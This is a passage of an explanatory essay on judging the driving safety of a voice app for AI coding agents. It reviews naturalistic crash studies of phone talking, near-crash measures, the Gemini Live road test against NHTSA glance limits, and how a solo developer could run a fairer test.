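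When people read these odds, 36% chose the gamble. Among others who saw no odds but could try each option as often as they liked before choosing, 72% did. Across the experiment's problems, people typically tried only about 15 times in all, or seven or eight times per option. Someone who tries the gamble seven times has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the loss.

The same thing happens to builders. Suppose an app causes a dangerous lapse on one trip in 100, and many builders each drive 50 trips with it and notice everything:

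- 61% see no lapse, and may conclude that the app never causes one.
- 31% see one, and would put the rate at one trip in 50.
- 9% see two or more, and would put it higher still.

The builders' estimates average one in 100, which is the true rate. But most of the estimates are too low, because a few unlucky builders have most of the bad experiences. A builder who trusts his own record will therefore probably think the app is safer than it is.

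Hertwig and colleagues also found that people gave more weight to what they had seen most recently, so a scare in the first week may count for little by the third month. Fox and Hadar replied in 2006 that luck in the small samples explained most of the effect, without people neglecting rare events. The builder misjudges the risk either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is luck, he needs other people's records as well as his own. If he is forgetting or discounting what he saw, a written log would help.

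### Which trials the public hears about

A builder whose trial went badly will usually fix the tool or give it up, so launch posts come mostly from people whose trials went well. Suppose 100 builders each test a voice app. Half the apps are harmless, and the other half cause a failure that the builder notices in 60% of trials. If only builders with clean trials launch, the public sees 70 apps with clean records, 20 of which are dangerous. Each clean record is still some evidence, since it lowers the chance that an app is dangerous from 50% to 29%. But someone who counts 70 launch posts without an incident may wrongly conclude that apps of this kind are safe, because builders didn't post about the 30 trials that went wrong.

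A builder can also unintentionally report only the favorable part of his testing. Say his app fails once a month on average. After each failure he changes something and starts counting again, and he launches after the first month without a failure. If none of his changes makes any difference, each month still has a 37% chance of being failure-free, and he has a 99.6% chance of getting at least one such month within a year. He can then truthfully write that he used the app for a month without a problem. Readers also need to know how many months of testing came before that one and what happened in them.

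Missing results don't always make a tool look better. In METR's follow-up, between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Those gaps probably made AI look less useful than it was. METR could work out the likely direction of the error because it had asked the programmers what they were leaving out. Someone reading launch posts can't do the same, because they have no way to ask the builders who never launched.

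## What large studies of real driving found about talking and crashing

The builder's fourth premise is that what he observed indicates how much harm his app causes. Crashes are too rare for him to count, so even a builder who notices everything has to judge his app by something more frequent, such as close calls or a feeling of distraction. These measures are useful only if they rise and fall with crashes. The best evidence on that comes from researchers who filmed thousands of people driving their own cars.

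### Cameras in ordinary cars

A *naturalistic driving study* records ordinary drivers for months with cameras and sensors, with no instructions and no experimenter in the car. In the first large one, *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study*, Dingus, Klauer and colleagues (2006) fitted 100 cars around Washington, DC, with radar, motion sensors and cameras covering five views, and recorded each car for 12 to 13 months. The 241 people who drove the cars covered about 2 million miles in almost 43,000 hours. They had 82 crashes, and the police heard about only 15 of them. Analysts could fully code 69 of the crashes, along with 761 *near-crashes*, in which someone avoided a collision only by braking or swerving almost as hard as the vehicle could.

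The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) did the same on a much larger scale. It covered 3,593 drivers in six parts of the United States between October 2010 and December 2013 (Owens, Dingus and colleagues, 2018, *Crash Risk of Cell Phone Use While Driving*). It recorded about 35 million miles of driving, more than a million hours of video, 1,541 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes, according to the study's *Overview*. About 40% of those crashes were low-risk tyre strikes, such as clipping a kerb on a tight turn, and none was fatal.

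Studies of recorded driving agree fairly well that handling a phone is associated with a higher risk of crashing. Reagan's overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Distracted driving*, estimates that drivers who text or otherwise manipulate a phone have two to six times the crash risk of undistracted drivers. The danger is greatest in crashes that the driver could have prevented. Owens and colleagues found that visual-manual phone tasks, which make the driver look away and operate a control, were associated with 1.8 times the odds of a crash of any kind and 7.8 times the odds of running into the car in front. Only 20 of the rear-end crashes involved such a task, so the second figure could be anywhere from 1.7 to 37.

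If a voice app replaces typing, it probably prevents some crashes. But it also adds talking, and researchers who used the SHRP 2 recordings to study how talking affects crash risk reached conflicting conclusions.

### One set of recordings, several answers

Researchers usually report an *odds ratio*, which compares how common an activity was just before crashes with how common it was in ordinary driving. A ratio of 1 means no difference. *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (Dingus, Guo and colleagues, 2016) found a ratio of 2.2 for talking on a hand-held phone.

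Young (2017), in *Talking on a Wireless Cellular Device While Driving*, repeated the calculation. In the six seconds around the start of the trouble that led to each crash, 34 drivers were talking and 235 were only driving, a ratio of about one to seven. In ordinary driving, the counts were 626 and 9,420, or about one to 15. The first ratio is 2.2 times the second.

However, 18 of the 34 talkers were also doing something else in those six seconds, while the comparison drivers were, by definition, doing nothing else. When Young left out everyone who was doing a second thing, 16 crashes remained and the ratio fell to 1.2. Another fair comparison would keep all 34 crashes and include comparison drivers who were also eating, chatting to passengers or adjusting the radio. Young's counts are then 34 to 776 before crashes and 626 to 18,991 in ordinary driving, a ratio of 1.3.

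Young also removed every record in which the driver made an error, such as cutting a corner or speeding. Only five crashes with talking remained, and the ratio was 0.9. This step is harder to accept, because if talking makes people cut corners, removing those crashes leaves part of the harm out of the estimate. Young argues that errors tend to begin before short tasks do, and that people speed less while talking, but five crashes are too few to settle the question.

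Comparing different drivers can make talking on the phone look more dangerous than it is, because young people crash more often and may also talk on the phone more. A *case-crossover* study avoids this problem by comparing each driver with himself at another time. Owens and colleagues used this design to match 566 crashes with 1,749 stretches of ordinary driving by the same people in the previous three months, at a similar hour and speed and in similar traffic, weather and light.

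| Analysis of SHRP 2 | Comparison driving | Odds ratio for hand-held talking (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dingus and colleagues, 2016 | Any driver, with no visible distraction, drowsiness or impairment | 2.2 (1.6 to 3.1) |
| Young, second tasks removed | The same | 1.2 (0.7 to 2.0) |
| Young, driver errors also removed | The same, without errors | 0.9 (0.3 to 2.3) |
| Owens and colleagues | The same driver in similar conditions, doing nothing else | 1.16 (0.50 to 2.70) |
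| Owens and colleagues | The same driver in similar conditions, doing anything except hand-held talking | 0.87 (0.51 to 1.47) |

The result also depends on which crashes are counted. David Kidd and Anne McCartt of IIHS found no significant effect of talking when they counted every crash, but a significant one when they left out the tyre strikes, according to IIHS's *Large naturalistic study provides new window on driver distraction* (2015). They had not adjusted for the driver's age or the road. Guo and colleagues found in 2016 that the extra risk from talking was limited to drivers aged 16 to 29, and Dingus and colleagues found no significant increase in risk from hand-held talking when they returned to the data in 2019, as Reagan reports.

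The estimates disagree less than they appear to, because their intervals overlap. The odds ratio of 1.16 gives little reassurance about talking while driving, since its interval runs from half the normal odds of a crash to 2.7 times those odds. The careful matching removed some likely sources of error but left too few crashes to rule out a doubling of the odds.

The right comparison also depends on what the driver would be doing without the app. If a voice app adds conversation to drives that would otherwise have been quiet, it should be compared with driving and doing nothing else. Comparison with all other driving is closer if the app replaces the podcasts, snacks and texts of an ordinary commute. The two Hacker News commenters who argued about Blue disagreed about this, and a single odds ratio can't settle it.

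A builder also should not always leave out the second tasks. Young counted 22 of them among the 34 talkers, and nine involved handling the phone itself, for instance to dial or browse. Someone studying conversation can reasonably set those nine aside, but a builder judging a phone app should keep them, because a driver who taps the screen to hear a reply again is using the app as its developer intended.

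All the figures in the table are for hand-held phones. SHRP 2 had no sound recordings, so the analysts often couldn't tell a hands-free call from someone singing. Owens and colleagues identified hands-free calls in only two crashes and 25 stretches of ordinary driving. Those numbers give an odds ratio of 0.09, which would mean that hands-free calls prevented about nine crashes in ten. The result is statistically significant, but Owens and colleagues rightly advise treating it with a great deal of caution.

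A driver who listens to an agent's spoken summary without replying looks undistracted on video, so analysts would probably put him in the comparison group. This would make talking look safer than it is.

### Calls in the billing records

The best-known estimate is much higher. In *Association Between Cellular-Telephone Calls and Motor Vehicle Collisions* (1997), Redelmeier and Tibshirani studied 699 drivers who owned mobile phones and had been in collisions that caused substantial damage but no injuries. They used phone bills to compare each driver's calls in the ten minutes before the collision with calls at the same time the day before. The risk of a collision was about four times as high during a call, and they found no evidence that hands-free phones were safer. McEvoy and colleagues used a similar method in 2005 with injured drivers in Australia and also found a fourfold risk.

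The weak point is the comparison with the day before. Ahram Online's *Studies may have overestimated mobile phone crash risk* explains Young's objection that people may not have been driving for the whole comparison period. Suppose a driver spends a tenth of his driving time on the phone and never uses it elsewhere. If he drove for only half of the comparison period, his phone bill will show half as many calls as if he had driven throughout, and talking will seem to double the risk of a crash even if it is harmless.

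Redelmeier and Tibshirani knew about this problem and asked the drivers whether they had been on the road. Owens and colleagues could check the SHRP 2 video instead. They found that only 84 of 900 crashes involved someone who had also been driving within ten minutes of the same time the previous day. This shows how much the earlier study depended on drivers' memories, though it doesn't prove that they misremembered. In those 84 cases, four drivers were talking on a hand-held phone before the crash and four had been talking on one the day before. The odds ratio is 1, with an interval from 0.25 to 4, so even this check can't quite exclude the fourfold risk.

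Young's corrected estimate for the 1997 data is 0.61, which would mean that talking protects drivers. The correction lowers the original figure by a factor of more than six, and its accuracy depends on the estimate of how long people were driving. The criticism gives good reason to doubt the fourfold risk, but much weaker reason to believe that phone calls prevent crashes.

### Slower reactions without a clear rise in crashes

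Experiments have produced more consistent results. According to Reagan, researchers who pooled many simulator and test-track studies found that phone conversations significantly delayed drivers' reactions but had little or no effect on how well they kept their lane, speed or following distance. Drivers also tend to fix their gaze on the centre of the road during conversations.

Drivers may stay distracted after a conversation ends. David Strayer and Joel Cooper of the University of Utah tested voice controls in ten 2015 car models with 257 drivers, and three phone assistants with another 65, for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a charity funded by American motoring clubs. Automotive Fleet's *Driver Distractions Extend 27 Seconds Beyond Act* (2015) reports that drivers using the worst systems could remain distracted for up to 27 seconds after finishing a task, and that even with the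 best they needed more than 15 seconds to recover. At 25 mph, the speed limit in the test, a car covers 990 feet in 27 seconds. If a commuter gave his agent a command every three minutes, the distraction after each command could take up another 15% of his drive.

That test used systems that are now old, and it measured distraction rather than crashes. But the results suggest that dictating is harder than chatting. On the researchers' scale, listening to the radio scores about 1, talking on the phone about 2, and a task designed to overload the driver 5. Sending a text with Apple's Siri scored 3.7. Even if phone calls turned out to be harmless, giving instructions to a coding agent might not be.

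A driver who reacts more slowly should crash more often, unless something offsets the delay. One possible explanation for the difference between the experiments and real driving is that drivers compensate by slowing down, leaving more space, or waiting for an easy stretch before they call. In *Relationship of near-crash/crash risk to time spent on a cell phone*, Farmer and colleagues (2015) analyzed year-long recordings of 105 drivers and found that cars travelled 5 to 6 mph slower around the start of a call than at other times. The drivers may have slowed down in order to call, or called because traffic was already slow. Either would reduce the risk of a serious crash, but drivers can't choose when to talk in an experiment where the researcher starts the conversation.

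Farmer and colleagues also found that reaching for, answering or dialling a phone nearly tripled the risk of a crash or near-crash, but they found no effect of the share of driving time spent on the phone on drivers' overall risk. This is weak evidence of compensation, because the expected effect was tiny. Using a phone in any way raised the risk by about 17% while it lasted, so using one for a tenth of driving time would raise a driver's overall risk by 1.7%, which is too little to detect in 105 drivers.

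National crash totals could also miss a small increase in risk. Farmer and colleagues point out that crash rates didn't rise as phones spread. Reagan cites a federal estimate that 5.8% of drivers are using a phone at any moment. If phone use quadrupled their crash risk, there would be about 17% more crashes, which might be noticeable. If it raised their risk by a fifth, there would be 1.2% more, which would be impossible to distinguish from the effects of other changes in cars and roads.

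The other explanation is that the road studies miss the effect. They can hardly detect hands-free calls, and most cover only the six seconds around the start of the trouble. If distraction lasts 27 seconds, a driver who hung up ten seconds earlier is still distracted, but the analysts count him as not talking. Owens and colleagues repeated their analysis with 30-second stretches, and the odds ratio for hand-held talking fell to 0.77. So the short window probably does not mask a very large effect, though the interval, from 0.24 to 2.48, again includes a doubling of the odds.

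The recordings make it unlikely that ordinary conversation quadruples the risk of a crash, but they don't rule out a 50% increase, which would matter a lot for a product with many users. A voice app for agents may also weaken any compensation by drivers. A driver can choose when to make a call, but an agent's summary is ready when the job is finished, which may be just as he joins a freeway. Reagan describes the effect of voice recognition on crash risk as unknown.

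### Counting near-crashes instead

Crash counts are almost useless to a single builder, because he is nearly as likely to go a year without a crash if his app doubles the crash rate as he is if it's harmless. A *surrogate measure* replaces a rare harm with something frequent enough to count, and near-crashes are the obvious candidate. The 100-Car drivers had 761 near-crashes in about 43,000 hours, or one every 57 hours. At that rate, a builder who drives 400 hours a year would have about seven, or about 14 if his app doubled the rate.

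Suppose he installs cameras and decides in advance to blame the app if they record 12 or more near-crashes in the year. He will reach 12 about 5% of the time if the app is harmless and about 74% of the time if it doubles the rate of near-crashes. A count of exactly seven is almost nine times as likely with a harmless app as with one that doubles the rate.

Counting near-crashes works better than counting crashes, but the example's assumptions are favorable to him in several ways. If the app raised near-crashes by a fifth, his count would reach the limit only 14% of the time. If he has the app on for a quarter of his driving and counts only the near-crashes in those 100 hours, he should expect 1.8 with a harmless app and 3.5 with one that doubles the rate. With a limit of five, he would detect the dangerous app 28% of the time.

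The builder also has to know his own normal rate of near-crashes, which varies widely between drivers. In the 100-Car Study, 17% of the drivers had no near-crash all year, while 18% had 13 or more. A builder in the second group who didn't know his normal rate would blame a harmless app. He could measure that rate by driving for another year with the cameras on and the app off, but both years' counts would be small, so he would detect a doubling of the rate less than half the time.

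The rate of one near-crash per 57 hours may be too high. Dingus and colleagues deliberately recruited many drivers under 25 and many who drove long distances, in an area with heavy traffic. SHRP 2 recorded one near-crash in about 370 hours. At that rate, the builder would have about one near-crash a year, or two if the app doubled the rate, and he would need more than six years to collect the seven in the example.

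Most of this difference probably comes from how the analysts searched for near-crashes or what they counted as one, rather than from dangerous roads or young drivers. The 100-Car Study recorded 380 near-crashes per million miles and SHRP 2 only 77, but their rates for crashes of all kinds were almost the same, about 41 and 44. If driving had been five times as dangerous in the first study, its drivers should have crashed more as well. Even the totals for SHRP 2 vary, since *Second strategic highway research program naturalistic driving study methods* gives more than 6,900 near-crashes in a similar number of miles. A builder therefore can't take his expected rate from a published study unless he finds and classifies near-crashes just as its analysts did.

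### Who decides what a near-crash is

The builder can't rely on his phone's motion sensor alone to identify near-crashes. Dingus and colleagues tried to define a near-crash by sensor readings alone, but had to give up because the readings were virtually identical to those from many ordinary driving situations, so someone had to watch the video. In SHRP 2, algorithms and drivers' reports produced about 700,000 possible crashes, of which analysts who checked the footage confirmed about 1,500.

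Watching the clips is feasible for one driver, since a trained analyst in the 100-Car Study could sort about 50 events an hour. But the builder knows which days he used the app, and he wants it to pass. A friend could judge the clips more fairly if the builder first removed the sound and dates, which could reveal whether the app was on.

### Whether near-crashes stand for crashes

Even with perfect coding, near-crash counts would misstate the app's effect on crashes if the app changed near-crashes and crashes by different amounts. IIHS calls the similarity between the two "open to question", and SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, warns that counting near-crashes may bias a study's results.

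The 100-Car records justify the doubt, because half of the near-crashes were conflicts with the vehicle in front, while the most common crashes involved no other vehicle. If an app made drivers twice as likely to drift off the road and changed nothing else, crashes would rise by 35% (from 69 to 93), based on the 100-Car counts. Near-crashes would rise by only 6% (from 761 to 809), so the builder's log would look normal.

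Conflicts with the vehicle in front also differ in how often they end in a crash. In the cases that Dingus and colleagues analysed in detail, drivers had 148 near-crashes and no crashes behind a car that was slowing down, and 115 near-crashes and 13 crashes behind a car that had stopped. A near-crash behind a slowing car seems to be much weaker evidence of danger than one behind a stopped car, so a total that counts them equally can mislead.

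Studies of phone use suggest that near-crashes stand in for crashes better for some tasks than for others. An early SHRP 2 analysis by Victor and colleagues (2015) combined crashes and near-crashes with the vehicle in front, and found an odds ratio of 5.6 for texting. Owens and colleagues, who counted only crashes, found 6.3 for texting in rear-end crashes, though with a very wide interval. For talking, Victor and colleagues found a ratio of 0.1, which taken literally would mean that talking prevented nine in ten of these conflicts, whereas crash-only estimates range from 0.87 to 2.2. The studies also differed in their comparison driving and in the kinds of crash they covered, so the use of near-crashes may not explain the gap. Still, a builder who relied on near-crashes could be badly wrong about talking, the activity his app adds.

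Such an error could plausibly arise because a near-crash ends with someone braking or swerving in time, and a distracted driver may do neither. Distraction could therefore increase his crashes without increasing his near-crashes. The 100-Car analysts put very close passes in which nobody reacted in a separate category and ranked it as less severe than a near-crash, although a driver who never brakes may be less attentive than one who brakes hard.

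## What a formal test with two dozen drivers measures

Drivers glance at screens and miss signals far more often than they nearly crash, so researchers can count thousands of glances and missed signals in a few hours. Monk and colleagues counted both in their road study of Gemini Live, published in January 2026, which is the closest published test to one of a voice app for agents. Google hired Exponent, a consulting firm, to run the study.

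### Twenty-four drivers and five tasks

The researchers recruited 32 people around Bowie, Maryland, to end up with 24: three women and three men in each of four age groups, from 18 to 60. They excluded six of the other eight for reasons such as poor driving, leaving early and faulty equipment, and the paper doesn't account for the remaining two. All the drivers already used a voice assistant at least three times a week.

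Each drove the same car around a set route, with an experimenter on board, and did five tasks:

- **Map:** follow a route on the car's screen for five minutes, with spoken directions switched off.
- **Phone call:** talk hands-free to another experimenter for about a minute and a half.
- **One question:** ask Gemini something and listen to the answer.
- **Conversation:** talk with Gemini for at least two rounds, on any topic.
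- **Overload task:** judge whether sums such as 6/3 + 1 = 3 are correct while memorising a list of words.

The map stayed on the screen during the other four tasks. It served as the easy comparison and the overload task as the hard one. Readers need both to judge whether missing 43% of signals is a lot.

Every driver did all five tasks, so a naturally slow driver was slow in each one and didn't distort the comparison. The researchers varied the order of the tasks (counterbalancing) so that no task always came last, when drivers were tired. Drivers practised beforehand so that Gemini wouldn't do badly just because it was new to them.

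### Signals missed while talking

The drivers had to respond to vibrations as part of the *Detection Response Task* (DRT), a standard test of mental load. A small device on the collarbone vibrates every three to five seconds, and the driver responds by pressing a switch. A press between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds after the vibration starts counts as a hit, and anything else counts as a miss.

| Task | Signals missed | Effect size compared with the map | Average glance at the screen | Total time looking at the screen |
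|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 28.7% | – | 0.58 s | 16.5 s |
| Phone call | 43.1% | 0.63 | 0.60 s | 13.2 s |
| Gemini, one question | 44.5% | 0.69 | 0.70 s | 5.6 s |
| Gemini, conversation | 43.0% | 0.63 | 0.63 s | 10.1 s |
| Overload task | 52.3% | 1.04 | 0.48 s | 13.3 s |

The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the measurements. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the results follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.63 means the average phone call had more misses than about 74% of the stretches with only the map.

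Talking to Gemini took about as much attention as talking on the phone. On a scale from following a map to doing a task that researchers use to overload people, it was also 60% to 67% of the way to the overload task. Both descriptions are accurate, but the phone comparison sounds more favorable.

"About as much" has a margin of error. Drivers missed 1.4 percentage points more signals when asking Gemini a single question than when on the phone, and the paper's statistics imply that the true gap could be anywhere from 7 points worse with Gemini to 4 points better. Monk and colleagues acknowledge that the DRT is good at separating easy tasks from very hard ones but less good at telling moderate ones apart. They also write that the overload task was harder than both uses of Gemini, although the difference in misses between the overload task and the single question was not statistically significant.

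Response times showed a similar pattern. Drivers took an average of 0.89 seconds to respond with the map, 0.99 while talking with Gemini, and 1.03 in the overload task. At 45 mph, a car travels about seven feet in the extra tenth of a second that the Gemini conversation added. These averages exclude missed signals, so they understate the delay.

Misses did not increase as conversations went on, up to 14 turns or six minutes. That is reassuring about short chats, but a commuter might direct agents for an hour.

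### Glances at the screen

The drivers wore glasses that recorded the direction of their gaze 100 times a second. Monk and colleagues compared the results with limits in the 2013 voluntary guidelines from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The guidelines cover screens and controls built into cars. They leave out the spoken part of a voice system, but no equivalent limits exist for speech.

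Under NHTSA's *Guidelines for Reducing Visual-Manual Driver Distraction*, 24 people each do a task once in a driving simulator, while following another car at 50 mph. At least 21 of them must meet each of these limits:

- No more than 15% of their glances away from the road last longer than two seconds.
- Their glances away from the road average two seconds or less.
- Those glances add up to 12 seconds or less over the whole task.

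If a task fails the test, the car should block it while driving. NHTSA (2013) chose glances as the measure because research had linked them to crash risk, and left out other measures, such as lane keeping, because no such link had been established.

Gemini easily met the limit on average glances, but so do tasks that NHTSA wants to block. Ranney, Baldwin and colleagues (2013), in *Driver Behavior During Visual-Manual Secondary Task Performance*, tested 72 drivers for the agency in a simple simulator. All of them kept their average glance under two seconds while entering an address into the navigation system, though none could finish without looking away from the road for more than 12 seconds in total. Ranney and colleagues considered the share of long glances a more promising measure, but address entry passed that too. Monk and colleagues don't report this share for Gemini.

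Only the single question met the 12-second limit. Conversations averaged 10.1 seconds, but too many drivers went over 12. The conversations did meet the looser 20-second limit in the car industry's own guidelines.

The 20-second limit has a weak basis. The industry group multiplied two seconds, which is longer than about 85% of glances at a radio, by ten, which is more glances than about 85% of radio-tuning attempts needed. Ranney and colleagues point out that the chance of ten such long glances in a row is close to zero. In the study that supplied the number of glances, tuning a radio took on average 6.9 glances of 1.1 seconds, or 7.6 seconds in all.

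Monk and colleagues reasonably reply that any long conversation will eventually exceed the 12-second limit on total time, and that short glances with long gaps between them are less dangerous than continuous button-pressing. They cite research suggesting that six seconds is enough to rebuild awareness of the road. The gaps in conversations averaged 7.4 seconds, which was long enough by that measure, although the total time was over the limit. With a single question, the total time was within the limit, but the gaps averaged only 3.9 seconds.

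Drivers looked at the screen for about 3 seconds a minute with only the map, 5 during a conversation with Gemini and nearly 10 when asking it a single question. Starting Gemini took two taps, which probably explains much of the difference. A commuter who sends an agent many short commands could therefore look at the screen more than one who chats, unless he can start the app by voice.

Exponent's summary of the project for prospective clients reports the average glances and calls the visual distraction acceptable under federal guidelines. It doesn't mention that conversations failed the 12-second limit.

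### How much a pass by 21 of 24 shows

Suppose a fraction p of all drivers could do a task within the limits. The chance that at least 21 of 24 randomly chosen drivers succeed is the chance of three failures or fewer:

p²⁴ + 24p²³(1 − p) + 276p²²(1 − p)² + 2,024p²¹(1 − p)³

The numbers 24, 276 and 2,024 are the ways of choosing which one, two or three drivers fail.

| Share of all drivers who could meet the limit | Chance that the task passes |
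|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4% |
| 75% | 11.5% |
| 85% | 50% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 95% | 97% |

A task that a quarter of drivers can't do safely has about a one-in-nine chance of passing the test. If a manufacturer ran the test three times and reported only the best result, the chance would rise to 31%.

Testing only the builder gives much weaker evidence. If he is a typical driver, his chance of meeting the limit is 75% if 75% of drivers could meet it, and 95% if 95% could. The likelihood ratio if he passes is therefore only 95/75, or about 1.3, compared with 97/11.5, or about 8.4, for the test with 24 drivers.

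Exactly 21 passes out of 24 still leaves a lot of doubt. Ranney and colleagues calculate a 95% interval of 69% to 96% for the share of all drivers who could do the task. To be confident that at least 85% of drivers could do it, a tester would need 46 passes out of 48.

They also divided their 72 drivers into three groups of 24 to see whether repeated tests agreed. When dialling a ten-digit number, 23, 22 and 19 drivers met the limit on long glances, so two groups passed and one failed. Measures of driving were less consistent across groups. When tuning the radio, drivers in one group varied their lane position significantly more than the proposed limit, but those in the other two groups and the full sample did not.

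### Five hours of conversation

Monk and colleagues planned six three-minute conversations for each driver, or about seven hours across all the drivers. The conversations averaged just over two minutes, so the total was about five hours, about as long as someone who drives two hours a day spends driving in half a working week.

Five hours without a crash would be almost no evidence of safety, because by the rule of three it would rule out only crash rates higher than one every 100 minutes. But in those five hours the collarbone device vibrated about 4,500 times, and the drivers missed about 1,900 of the signals. The study is informative about distraction because it measured frequent events, compared them across tasks and included 24 varied drivers. A builder could learn less about distraction from driving ten times as long without those features.

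### Whether the results support "safe deployment"

Monk and colleagues conclude that the results support the "safe deployment" of such assistants in cars. They didn't measure crashes, braking or lane keeping, but infer safety from the finding that Gemini demands about as much attention as a hands-free call, which they regard as low-risk. Their evidence that Gemini is safe can therefore be no stronger than the evidence that hands-free calls are. The recordings of real driving make a large increase in risk from ordinary talking unlikely, but they can't exclude a moderate one, and they include hardly any identified hands-free calls.

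Eleven of the drivers disagreed that Gemini took the same mental effort as a call, and six of those eleven said it took more.

The test conditions were also easy. The route had no highways, little traffic, few traffic lights and no speed limit above 45 mph. None of the drivers was over 60 or new to voice assistants. They chatted about topics of their choice, which is probably easier than deciding whether a coding agent may delete a directory.

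The analysis left out some of the difficult moments. The researchers could drop a trial if the driver missed a turn, the connection failed or the traffic was unusually hard, and replace it with one of the driver's practice trials on the road. They don't say how often they did this. Dropping a trial because the connection failed is reasonable if the aim is to measure how demanding a conversation is when the connection works. But distraction may cause a missed turn, so dropping those trials could hide part of its effect. When a student driver stopped suddenly in front of the test car, the experimenter paused the tasks until the participant was ready to go on, which no one would do for a commuter.

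In one respect the test was harder than ordinary use, because the drivers couldn't choose when to talk.

Google employed two of the researchers, paid for the study, helped conceive it and took part in the decision to submit it for publication. This involvement doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the paper does report the failed 12-second test. It is a better reason to question the wording of the conclusion than to question the miss rates.

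The product has also changed since the test, or at least behaves differently outside it. The drivers used a pre-release version and could end a conversation by saying "stop". For Android Authority's *Gemini Live on Android Auto is brilliant — and very broken* (2026), Rita El Khoury tried the released version in a rental car in Romania. She said "stop", "cancel" and dozens of variations, but had to reach out and tap a red button each time. Spoken directions from Google Maps also ended her conversations, much as they had silenced DashVox. The formal test could not have found that fault, because the researchers had switched spoken directions off.

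So one person found in a trip or two of ordinary use what 24 instrumented drivers had missed. She had no way to measure the distraction, though she felt that talking to Gemini kept her awake and focused. Her experience also shows how quickly a test result can become outdated. In May 2026, *Do more and have more fun with the next generation of Android* (Kim, 2026) reported that more than 250 million cars can run Android Auto. Few of their drivers will use Gemini Live exactly as the people in Bowie did.

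The results do support the narrower conclusion that, on quiet roads, regular users of voice assistants have about as much attention to spare when chatting with Gemini as they do on a hands-free call.

### Steadier driving with ChatGPT

A simulator study at Virginia Tech, *ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025), reached a more favourable result. Forty people drove a moving-base simulator in three conditions: alone, with an agent that spoke scripted lines, and with a ChatGPT-based agent that could converse. With the ChatGPT agent, drivers changed speed less abruptly, moved sideways more gently and wandered less in their lane. They also trusted and liked it more than the scripted agent.

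Bond and colleagues conclude that such agents could make driving safer. Conversation may well help a bored or tired driver, and they cite an experiment in which a verbal task improved lane keeping late in a long drive. But steady driving is weak evidence of attention to hazards. Phone conversations slow drivers' reactions but hardly affect their lane keeping, so a driver talking to an agent could stay in lane and still brake late for a pedestrian.

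The agent also had a different purpose from a coding assistant. Bond and colleagues designed it as a companion that could respond with empathy, and the drivers asked it for entertainment and help with driving. A coding assistant that reports a failed build gives the driver something else to think about.

### What a lone developer could copy

Random assignment is the easiest part of a formal test for a builder to copy. He can divide his working days into pairs and toss a coin to decide which day of each pair he drives with the app. The other day is his baseline. If he chose the days himself, he would tend to use the app on easy days, which would make it look safer than it is.

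He must count each day as an app day or a non-app day according to the coin flip. If he leaves the app off during a stressful drive on an app day, that drive still counts with the app days. Otherwise the app's results would leave out the worst drives.

He also needs to count something, such as glances away from the road that last more than two seconds, which a camera aimed at his face can record. Someone else should score the video and note which day in each pair had more of these glances, since NHTSA advises that scorers should not be closely involved in developing the device. If the app made no difference, the app day would have more long glances in at least nine of ten pairs only about 1% of the time (11 chances in 1,024).

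A DRT kit would measure mental load, which a camera can't record. It gives a signal every four seconds on average, or about 900 an hour. If a builder missed 29% of the signals in an hour without the app and 43% in an hour with it, chance variation in individual responses would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

But he might have been more tired in the second hour, which would affect all 900 responses from that hour. Twenty 15-minute sessions in random order, half of them with the app, would be much more convincing than two long ones. Including a few phone calls and a few rounds of the sums-and-words task would show him where the app falls between the two.

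Before the first session, he should set the number of sessions, write down the pass criterion and send it to someone. For example, the app might fail if drivers' miss rate is more than five percentage points higher with it than on a phone call.

He still knows which sessions use the app. If he wants the app to do well, he can concentrate harder on the switch in those sessions, and his driving may get worse as a result. The DRT results therefore need a second measure alongside them, such as how fast he brakes.

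### Testing without adding risk

A builder shouldn't wear a DRT kit alone on a public road. It gives him another task every few seconds, and no experimenter is there to stop the test when traffic becomes difficult. The sums-and-words task would be worse. Both belong in a simulator, where the car in front can brake at random moments and a late response hurts no one. A steering wheel, pedals and a large screen would not meet NHTSA's specification, which calls for a large part of a real car's cabin, but they would be enough for a rough comparison of driving with and without the app.

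He can test the app's screen in a parked car. Instead of a simulator test, NHTSA accepts one in which the participant wears goggles that alternate between open and closed every 1.5 seconds. The limit is 12 seconds of open time, or eight views. This would be a good test of the DashVox row that shows the latest reply, since a user who needs ten views to find, read and tap it is looking away for too long.

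If the app passes both tests, the coin-toss trial on the road needn't add any risk for drivers who already commute with the app, because they would drive without it on half the days. The camera doesn't require them to do anything. But drivers who don't yet use the app at the wheel should stay in the simulator, because the trial would have them add a possible hazard to real traffic.

### What stays out of reach

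A builder who tests a device himself has tested it with only one driver, however careful he is. NHTSA would not accept him as a participant, because its guidelines call for people who are unfamiliar with the device and have no financial or other interest in the result.

The ages of the drivers tested could alone decide whether a task passes. Ranney and colleagues found that driving performance in the simulator varied more between age groups than between tasks, and that older drivers did worst. Dialling a ten-digit number failed the 12-second test because only 57 of the 72 drivers met the limit. Without the 24 drivers aged 60 or over, 42 of the remaining 48 met it, and the task passed. A 30-year-old developer who tests only himself and friends his own age leaves out the older drivers, who are most likely to have trouble.

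Monk and colleagues paid each participant $225. At that rate, recruiting 24 drivers would cost $5,400, before equipment and staff. A start-up with investors could afford that, but someone giving away a free app probably couldn't.

A company that paid for the full test would still not know the app's crash rate. Researchers can measure how many more signals drivers miss when they talk, but nobody has established how many missed signals correspond to one extra crash.

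## How regulators and platforms treat phones, apps and add-on devices

The glance limits that Monk and colleagues applied to Gemini Live come from guidelines for equipment that carmakers build into their cars. They don't cover an app on a driver's own phone or watch. For those apps, NHTSA has written a proposal, the European Commission has issued a recommendation, and Apple has set conditions a developer must meet for an app to appear on the car's screen.

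### Three phases, one of them finished

NHTSA planned its guidelines on driver distraction in three phases, all of them voluntary.

| Phase | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Screens and controls built into the car | Final since April 2013 |
| 2 | Screens and controls of portable and aftermarket devices | Proposed in December 2016 |
| 3 | Voice interfaces | No guidelines as of January 2026 |

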